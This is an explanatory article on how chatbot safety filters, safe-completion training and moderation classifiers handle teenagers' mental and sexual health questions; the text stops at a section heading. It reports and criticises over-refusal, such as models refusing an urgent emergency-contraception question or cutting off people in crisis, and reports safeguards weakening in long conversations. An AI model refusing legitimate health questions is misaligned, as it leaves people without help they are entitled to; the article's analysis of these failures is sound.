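# How Reliable Chatbot Safety Filters Are on Mental and Sexual Health Questions

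## What safety filters are and what they have to do

A safety filter, which engineers also call a guardrail, is any part of a chatbot meant to stop harmful answers. Some filters are behaviors that a company trains into the language model, and others are separate programs that check what users write and what the chatbot replies. Filters matter in health because people, including children, now ask chatbots about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, contraception and sex. Most have an ordinary reason for asking, but a few are in danger, and the company that runs the chatbot sees only what they type.

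ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, built for any task from homework to computer code. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Its maker is selling affection and role-play, so a filter strict enough to block them would defeat the chatbot's purpose. Nearly three in four American teenagers had used a companion chatbot by 2025, according to a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reproduced by CHC, a children's health organisation in California. A third of the teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something that happened in the chat, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

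OpenAI's rules prohibit ChatGPT from suggesting to users under 18 that it has feelings for them. Yet *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that ChatGPT still talks like a friend to teenagers who treat it as a person. The report comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within Common Sense Media that gets some of its money from companies whose products it tests. In a separate assessment of Claude, Common Sense Media argued that an all-purpose assistant cannot reliably choose between informing, listening and referring someone to human help.

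### From message to reply

Older, scripted health chatbots matched each question to an answer a developer had written in advance, so they could not say anything unexpected. This made them safer but less useful. *Toward Safe Evolution of Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Conversational Agents* (Park, Singh and Wisniewski, 2024) reviewed research on such tools for adolescents and found complaints that the sexual health ones only repeated mainstream advice already easy to find online.

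A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the software combines it with the earlier conversation and with instructions from the company that the user does not see. The model then writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, basing each on all the text before it. Because the model writes each reply on request, nobody has checked it in advance.

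A company can intervene before the model replies, within the model itself, on the finished reply, or on the user's account. For example, a 15-year-old girl might write, "my friend keeps hurting herself and made me promise not to tell. how do i know if its serious?"

Before the chatbot replies, a classifier reads the message and gives it a score. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. A score above some threshold triggers an action, such as blocking the message or, on Claude's website, showing a banner with routes to a helpline or a trained professional. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at more length before answering. A classifier would probably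 catch the girl's message because it mentions self-harm outright, but it might miss a vaguer one.

**In the model.** What the model writes next depends mostly on its training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and direct people who express suicidal intent to a helpline. Newer models also learn safe completion, which means giving the safe part of an answer and leaving out the rest. For this girl, a good reply would explain which signs call for urgent help, say that a promise of secrecy should not stop her from telling an adult she trusts, and offer a helpline, without mentioning methods. A flat refusal would also leave out methods, but it would give her none of this help.

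A second check can run on the finished reply. OpenAI's classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who have not logged in. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that some content had slipped past this check, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. A crude check could also make the opposite mistake and block a useful answer to the girl, since any such answer has to discuss self-harm.

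**On the account.** The last set of filters works across a person's use of the service, and much of what they do depends on whether the company knows that she is 15. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explained that the company places users in a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes this version as a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features added to the ordinary product. Parents can also link their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said that these parents cannot read the teenager's conversations, but that the company may warn them in rare cases, when its systems and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. In this example the warning would go to the girl's family rather than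 to the family of the friend who is hurting herself.

Companies describe these layers as defence in depth, expecting one to catch what another lets through. This is reasonable up to a point, but the layers largely process the same text, so if one classifies a message as harmless, there is a fair chance the others will too.

### Why health questions are hard to filter

The girl may be telling the truth, or she may be the one who is hurting herself and have written "my friend" because it was easier. A novelist or a student preparing a talk for a health class could send nearly the same question.

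Lists of forbidden words make poor safety filters. A list that blocks the word "suicide", for example, also blocks advice on preventing it. Park and colleagues note that older "safe search" tools relied heavily on keywords and adapted poorly. Classifiers do better because they process whole sentences, but they still detect a text's topic more readily than its purpose. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide along with possible suicidal thoughts. Flagging both seems sensible when it triggers a banner, but would be much worse if it triggered a refusal.

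The evidence of risk is often elsewhere in the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request that looks ordinary can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. Those signs may even be in another chat. In rare, high-risk cases, a model therefore writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. An old remark could then lead the chatbot to misread a new, innocent question. OpenAI tested for this and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with the summaries and without them. That is mildly reassuring, but the company ran the test itself, and an average over everyday chats could hide problems in the few where a summary changes the answer.

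A filter can fail in two ways. It can miss a harmful answer or a person at risk, or it can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless message or reply as dangerous. Researchers call it over-refusal when a false alarm leads the chatbot to decline a legitimate question.

The case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, shows how serious the consequences can be when a filter misses a danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported that before her death she had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and to nobody else, including her therapist, parents and best friend. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a chatbot may hold the only record of the danger. Because she was an adult, no teenage setting or warning to parents would have applied.

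The harm from over-refusal is less visible. Adolescents often avoid professional help because of stigma, embarrassment, cost or fear that someone will find out, and Park and colleagues add that young people in sexual minorities are even less likely to seek it. If a chatbot turns away someone who came to it for those reasons, they may not try anywhere else. Anthropic says it works with a crisis-support organisation so that Claude can give nuanced replies about self-harm and mental health instead of refusing to engage.

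With a given classifier, a company can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the filter does when it flags a conversation and on how many harmless conversations there are for each dangerous one. A miss can be fatal, while an unneeded helpline number causes only a moment's irritation, which is a reason to accept many false alarms. That reason is weaker when the filter blocks an answer or prompts a call to a parent, because a false alarm then does far more harm.

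### How many people ask

The fullest recent figures on children come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which the Youth AI Safety Institute published in June. The report calls it a census, but it is an online survey of a sample of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, conducted in March 2026. Of those surveyed, 67% had used an AI chatbot.

| Age | Have used a chatbot (all children) | Have asked AI about their health or body (AI users) | Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (AI users) |
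|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 58% | 42% | 29% |
| 13–15 | 71% | 60% | 39% |
| 16–17 | 77% | 75% | 48% |
| All | 67% | 57% | 37% |

The last two columns need some care because "AI" in this survey includes the summaries above search results, so not every health question went to a chatbot. "Health or body" could mean acne or contraception. The polling firm SSRS reached the children through their parents, so some children may have kept quiet about private questions.

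Other surveys have found lower rates of emotional use. The Pew Research Center polled 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in late 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots but only 12% used them for emotional support, as Courthouse News reported. The survey wording probably explains much of the gap, since a teenager can talk to a chatbot about a quarrel without thinking of it as emotional support. Pew also found that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Gemini and 20% for Meta AI, according to Scientific American.

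The general surveys have less information on sexual matters. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reported on a separate annual survey in which many young people had turned to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, some of them sexual.

Most children still turn to people first. In the Common Sense Media survey, 73% would take a health question to a trusted adult first and 12% to a chatbot, though 27% of daily AI users would start with a chatbot. For feelings and personal problems, only 5% of children would start with a chatbot, compared with 16% of the least happy children, who rated their lives at 6 or lower out of 10. So the children who take their troubles to a chatbot first seem to be disproportionately those for whom a filter's miss would matter most.

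Adults may not find out when a chatbot gives a child unsuitable content. Of the children who had used chatbots, 17% said one had told or shown them something that was not all right or not meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

Most teenage use is nonetheless brief. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to company figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These long sessions deserve attention despite being rare, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in very long conversations.

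### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best-known numbers for users of all ages come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

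These small percentages represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society reported them as about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, which implies some 800 million weekly users. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion. If the share with signs of suicidal planning were unchanged, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

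To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to look for matching conversations in real ChatGPT traffic. These conversations are hard to count because they are so rare. OpenAI describes a trade-off between recall, the fraction of worrying conversations that its system finds, and precision, the fraction of flagged conversations that are worrying. To find enough of the real cases, it has to accept false alarms.

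Suppose, for example, that 1,500 people in a million, or 0.15%, show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. Only about 12% of the flags are right, and a company that counted flags would report a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, the reported rate would be 0.23%. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's announcement gives neither rate for its own system. The company warns that small differences in method can change the results considerably, and that later figures may not be comparable.

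The 0.15% figure could also be too low, because it counts only explicit signs and leaves out people who hint or pretend to ask for a friend. The estimates are based on what people typed, not on diagnoses. OpenAI did not break them down by age, so they don't show how many of these people were children.

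## How a model is trained to answer or refuse

OpenAI also uses the written guides with which it counted conversations about suicide when it trains its models. These guides, which the company calls taxonomies, describe signs of danger and good and bad replies. The work has five steps: OpenAI defines the problem, starts measuring it, checks its definitions with outside experts, retrains the model and measures again.

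### Deciding what a good reply is

The definitions build on the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. The 2025 version bars the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and neither users nor outside developers can switch that rule off. The rule applies even when a user only hints at self-harm. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item that could be used for self-harm. Naming a shop would break the rule, so the model should express concern and suggest a helpline instead.

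Much of the judgement concerns wording. When a user writes that they might kill themselves, the Spec rejects a reply that opens by saying the chatbot is not a therapist and then gives a helpline number. It also rejects cheerful encouragement and any attempt to change the subject. The approved reply acknowledges what the person has said and suggests contacting someone they trust before giving a helpline number. A test that only checked for a crisis referral would pass the rejected "not a therapist" reply as well.

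OpenAI relied on clinicians for these distinctions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners worked on its October 2025 update, out of a pool of nearly 300 who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, while others rated or analysed different models' replies or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged the new model substantially better than the old one.

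The experts agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time, a level OpenAI calls fair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in clinical practice, but it leaves OpenAI without an agreed answer to train towards for roughly a quarter of replies.

### From examples and grades to behaviour

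OpenAI's announcement of the clinicians' work gives little detail about the retraining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper by the company's researchers (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), describes the two-stage method used for its reasoning models.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples. To make them, the researchers give an existing model a user's message and the relevant policy, and tell it to consult the policy before answering. They record its reasoning and answer, and use another model to filter out examples with unsafe answers. They then train the new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the message, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

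Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes replies to many messages, other models grade them, and training adjusts the model to make the kinds of reply that scored well more likely.

Training makes some replies much more likely than others, but it does not install a fixed rule such as "if the user mentions suicide, give a helpline number". The model must also respond to messages for which nobody wrote an example. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why models fall short of the rules. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, it might have learned to react to the word "suicide" rather than to the danger, and examples that all contained the word would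 not reveal the mistake.

Anthropic trains Claude using a "constitution" of written principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' rules. A model criticises and scores replies, which reduces the need for human graders and lets a company grade far more replies than 170 clinicians could read. However, any kind of error the grading model misses is likely to carry over into the model it trains. OpenAI's method has the same weakness because it also uses models as graders.

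In October 2026, OpenAI revised its rulebook for models, the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values, including harm minimisation and care, so that models could exercise judgement where their instructions do not address a situation. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, those examples will be of limited use for health questions, where difficult cases cause most of the problems.

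The last step is to test the trained model against the rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, ran OpenAI's models through 596 short conversations that covered 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a median of 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per point, so it provides little evidence about any single rule, such as the one on self-harm. The conversations were also simple, everyday ones. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader and may have favoured its own style of answer.

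### Refusal and safe completion

Earlier safety training taught a model to either answer a request or refuse it, depending on how the user's message sounded. Yuan and colleagues show an older OpenAI model, o3, fully answering a technical question about pyrotechnics and refusing a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive replies, describes safety built around refusals as potentially shallow and brittle. The result is perverse in mental health, where someone who hides their distress may get a full answer while someone who admits it is refused.

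Safe-completion training shifts the judgement from the question to the answer. The model learns to answer harmless questions in full, to give only general guidance where a topic is restricted, and to decline when no part of the request is safe, with a brief reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each reply for safety, *s*, and another scores it for helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

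*r* = *h* × *s*

A seriously unsafe reply therefore gets no reward, even if it is helpful, and a safe reply gets little if it is useless. A reply that withholds what the user asked for can still count as helpful and score well if it explains why and offers a good alternative.

Suppose a teenager writes, "ive been skipping meals to lose weight for prom and now i get dizzy in class. how do i make it stop?" A model trained on refusals might treat this as a request for help with extreme dieting and decline, which would leave her unaware that the dizziness is a warning sign. Or it might treat it as an ordinary question about dizziness and offer tips that help her keep skipping meals. A safe completion would explain that she may not be eating enough, describe the symptoms that need urgent care, and encourage her to eat and to talk to a doctor or an adult she trusts. It would leave out anything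 that made the diet easier to keep up or hide.

With invented scores, the grading might look like this:

| Reply | Safety (*s*) | Helpfulness (*h*) | Reward (*h* × *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips for continuing the diet without dizziness | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explains the danger and where to get help | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, plus one tip that makes skipping meals slightly easier | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

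The last row shows a drawback of multiplying the scores. A slightly unsafe reply can earn more than a fully safe one if it scores higher on helpfulness, so the safety grader's penalty for small violations matters a lot. A grader may underestimate the effect of a seemingly trivial tip on someone with an eating disorder.

A 15-year-old might write, "the condom broke last night. can i get the morning after pill without my mom finding out". This is a legitimate and urgent health question, because emergency contraception generally works better the sooner someone takes it. A model trained on refusals could easily wrongly refuse to answer, since the message combines sex, a minor and a secret. Safe-completion training ought to produce a full answer that covers the options, the time limits and where to go, and says that age and privacy rules vary by location.

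A model trained with safe completion may give a user a partial answer when she needs a full one. Because the graders also reward indirect help, a warm reply that only suggests seeing a doctor or talking to a parent might score nearly as well as one that answers her question, and following that suggestion could delay her by a day. A test that counted only refusals would not detect this problem.

### What OpenAI's safe-completion tests found

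Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and compared them. They also compared o3, trained on refusals, with GPT-5 Thinking, trained on safe completions, though these two differ in many other ways. Each model wrote four replies to each of about 9,000 prompts sampled from real ChatGPT use, and another model graded the replies.

In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version was safer than the other version on ambiguous requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered cautions and alternatives where the other version only refused. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

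The researchers also had outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policies, compare pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, compared with 87% of the others. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other reply 30% of the time. The share of replies they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe completion, so the remaining failures tended to be milder.

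This is good evidence for the method in general, but weaker evidence for its use in mental health. The results cover illicit activity, erotica, hate speech and private information, with no separate figures for self-harm or eating disorders, and the human reviewers looked only at illicit activity. Success in those areas may not carry over to mental health, where the model is supposed to respond differently. Under the policy on wrongdoing, it should disengage politely when a user states a clear intent to do harm, but under the Model Spec's mental health guidance, it should never quit the conversation.

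### OpenAI's rules for users under 18

In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec, for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

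OpenAI classes the principles as hard rules, so a teenager cannot turn them off by asking. The principles supplement the general Spec. The table combines both with a list of teenage content limits that OpenAI published in October 2025.

| Topic | Allowed | Forbidden or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Talking about feelings, suggesting helplines and trusted people, urging a teenager in immediate danger to contact emergency services | Encouraging self-harm or helping someone do it |
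| Body image and eating | Sympathy, and healthier alternatives to what the teenager proposes | Helping someone starve themselves or hide it; promoting extreme beauty ideals |
| Sex education | Factual explanations of sex and reproduction | Graphic or explicit content |
| Roleplay | Stories and characters without sexual, romantic or violent roleplay | Sexual, romantic or violent roleplay |

The entry on sex education depends partly on inference. The general Spec gives the example of a blunt question about what happens during intercourse. Explaining the biology is correct, and refusing because the question is erotic is a violation. This should hold for teenagers too, since the December announcement keeps the general Spec in force for them, but the announcement also tells the model to take extra care with "graphic or explicit content". Instructions for putting on a condom are in one sense explicit,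 but they are also basic health education. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns outside developers that poorly defined policies can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering.

Age makes a clearer difference to roleplay. The 2025 Spec generally barred explicit erotica for everyone but allowed a "steamy" story if it was not explicit. For teenagers, the limits also cover romantic roleplay, even when it is not explicit.

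The principles also call for extra care when a teenager asks the model to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. That makes sense for someone hiding an eating disorder. The 15-year-old asking about the morning-after pill also wants privacy, but she is trying to get healthcare, and a model that handled both requests the same way would fail her. The model may have only a sentence or two to go on when telling the two requests apart.

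### Why protection weakens in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI made the admission as the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his death. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*.

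OpenAI did not explain why this happens, but the way a model works suggests some likely causes. A model bases its next words on the conversation so far, and in a long conversation much of that text is its own earlier replies. If those replies have gradually come to agree with a user's hopelessness, the next one will probably do the same. The model may also have had less training on conversations this long. And the warning signs may be spread so thinly that no single message looks alarming.

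The 2025 Model Spec explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts the model still receives. If the shortened version left out an early mention of suicide, a later question could look harmless.

By October 2025, OpenAI had built a test from long, difficult conversations that were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in these conversations. The test covered long conversations, but a person can also mention suicide in one conversation and start a new one the next day.

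### Safety summaries

OpenAI announced remedies for both problems in May 2026. It updated its policies and trained ChatGPT to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another.

ChatGPT is supposed to use these notes only when they bear on a serious safety concern. If someone wrote about wanting to die on Monday, then asked a factual question about a medicine in a new chat on Thursday, ChatGPT should use the note as a reason to leave out dangerous details and steer the person towards help. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

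Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can distort replies in a later conversation that contains nothing to correct it.

OpenAI measured the effect on simulated high-risk conversations:

| Test | Gain in safe replies: suicide and self-harm | Gain in safe replies: harm to others |
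|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These are relative gains on hard cases that the company chose itself, and its post gives no absolute failure rate. An improvement of 50% could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60% of cases, leaving four failures in ten, or from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten.

A rate of safe replies cannot exceed 100%, so a rate that rose by half must have started at two-thirds or lower. If OpenAI calculated the gain this way, ChatGPT failed to give the intended reply in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm conversations before the update. This is far worse than the 95% reliability the company had reported seven months earlier. The two tests presumably used different conversations, and the gap shows how much such results depend on which hard cases a company picks.

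The October 2026 Model Spec added a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a person intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The safety summaries were narrower when OpenAI announced them, covering self-harm and harm to others. The company named biology and cybersecurity, but not eating disorders, as areas to which it might extend the method. A teenager who mentioned skipping meals in one chat and asked for a weight-loss plan in the next might therefore get no extra caution.

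## Classifiers that screen messages and replies

Because training cannot guarantee good replies, companies also run classifiers on messages and replies. A classifier is separate from the model that writes the replies, so a company can replace it or make it stricter for teenagers without retraining that model.

### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI's omni-moderation is a classifier that outside developers can add to their own chatbots. It gives a score for each category of harm and an overall yes-or-no flag. According to OpenAI's guide, one request can return scores for both the user's message and the chatbot's reply.

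The table lists five of the categories, with definitions adapted from NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide for developers. The last two columns show invented scores, from 0 to 1, for two earlier example messages, one from the girl worried about a friend who hurts herself and one from the 15-year-old asking about the morning-after pill.

| Category | What it covers | Friend who self-harms | Broken condom |
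|---|---|---|---|
| self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's stated intention to self-harm | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouraging self-harm or explaining how to do it | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

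At a threshold of 0.5 for every category, the system would flag the first message and pass the second. At 0.3, it would flag both, although the second is an ordinary health question.

The "sexual" category depends on the content's purpose, so an explanation of how condoms work shouldn't count. The "sexual/minors" category depends on who appears in the content, regardless of the user's age. But a teenager who asks about her own sex life is mentioning a minor in a sexual context, so a classifier that has learned to react to that combination could wrongly flag her question.

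OpenAI also uses several of these category names in its system cards, including the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The scores there measure how often the chatbot's replies stayed within policy, not how accurate the classifier is.

A guard model does the same job with a language model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how this works for Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025. The developer's software sends the model a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories involved. To check a reply, the software also includes the user's question, because the same reply can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another.

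Developers can also get a score from a classifier that gives a one-word answer. A language model calculates a probability for each word it might write next, so developers can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score and apply a threshold to it. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains this method for an earlier version of Llama Guard.

Llama Guard 4's self-harm category covers anything that enables, encourages or excuses suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. Its sexual category covers erotic descriptions and explicit depictions of sex acts, and child exploitation has a separate category. The default list also forbids specialised medical advice, so a good answer about emergency contraception could break the rules even if it contains nothing sexual. Meta allows developers to rewrite the medical advice category to avoid this. NVIDIA offers a guard model with a "Needs Caution" label for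 less clear-cut content.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and written policies

Word lists are crude but fast and predictable, and they still work well for narrow jobs, such as checking whether a reply contains a helpline number.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tested a filter that searches mental health replies for the American emergency numbers 988 and 911. It checks one of four rules set by two trainee clinical psychologists, which requires a crisis resource when someone is in danger. The researchers compared the filter with a language model that judged replies against the same rules. Of 65 replies that already included a crisis resource, the model marked 55 as needing one. It could find the resources but not reliably apply the rule, since it correctly identified a resource in 54 of those 55 replies when the researchers asked only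 whether one was present.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to train a classifier. People label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training adjusts the classifier until it reproduces their labels. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the examples. It is quick and cheap to run, but the company has to retrain it if the policy changes.

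Other guard models take the policy as part of their input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning about how the policy applies. A developer can change the policy by editing a document. In March 2026, OpenAI published teenage safety policies for the model. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). This first release had no separate policy on suicide, and OpenAI called the release a starting point, not a guarantee of safety.

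This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. On this strict test, the larger version was correct 46.3% of the time, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal equivalent, was correct 52.2% of the time. OpenAI did not report separate results for self-harm.

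Reasoning through a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI therefore uses a small, fast classifier to find conversations about self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then examines in detail. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users do not have to wait, but part of a harmful reply could then appear before the system intervenes.

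### What the system does after a flag

The mildest response a classifier can trigger is a banner with crisis resources. Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, has a classifier that works independently of the model writing the replies. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Ash's maker, explain in *Beyond Simulations* that when the classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app displays crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The conversation can continue normally, which suits someone who is discussing a suicide attempt from years ago.

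Some systems change the reply. The filter that Lyu and colleagues built either adds a line recommending professional help or replaces the whole reply with a standard message. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, uses three levels: continue the conversation, continue it and show resources, or block it with a fixed message when the risk is high, which means the person in most danger gets the least conversation. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) argue that cutting someone off can itself be a safety failure, because it may add to their shame and discourage them from telling anyone else.

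An alternative is to keep the conversation going but steer it. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested this at Sword Health, a digital health company. When their system confirms a risk, it adds a clinical protocol to the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot writes its own reply. Psychologists who didn't know there were two versions judged replies written with and without the protocol in conversations with simulated patients. The estimated chance of an appropriate response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker, open model. The psychologists agreed only moderately on what counted as appropriate, but that disagreement can't easily explain an improvement as large as Qwen's.

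OpenAI can also switch a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model or pass it to human reviewers. In August 2025, the company said that a small team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and that the team can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. At that time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. It now has people review possible self-harm cases before it alerts a parent.

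### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three measures of a classifier's performance use four counts: people at risk whom it flags (true positives, *TP*), people at risk whom it misses (false negatives, *FN*), people not at risk whom it leaves alone (true negatives, *TN*), and people not at risk whom it flags (false positives, *FP*).

Sensitivity = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Specificity = *TN* / (*TN* + *FP*)

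Positive predictive value = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

Recall is also called sensitivity, and precision is also called positive predictive value. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom the classifier does not flag. Predictive value depends heavily on how common the problem is.

Suppose again that 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 95%. The table shows the results for two assumed levels of specificity.

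| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom it flags | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 75 | 75 |
| Other people whom it flags | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 59% |

At 99% specificity, the classifier wrongly flags only one in a hundred people who are not at risk, but there are 998,500 of them, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by seven to one. Finding every person at risk would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 12% to 13%. When a problem is this rare, nearly all improvement in predictive value has to come from reducing false alarms.

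Results from real users show the same effect. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, of which six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. A language model the researchers used to audit the app had flagged all six and five others. Its specificity was 99.2%, but only 55% of its flags were right. If 0.15% of conversations had involved such risks, instead of 1%, only about 15% of its flags would have been right at the same error rates. Its sensitivity of 100% is also very uncertain because it is based on only six cases.

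Many systems check every message, which gives them more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a person who sent 20 of them would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one. In the tests by Areias and colleagues, specificity was 96% for single messages but 85% for whole conversations.

### Moving the threshold

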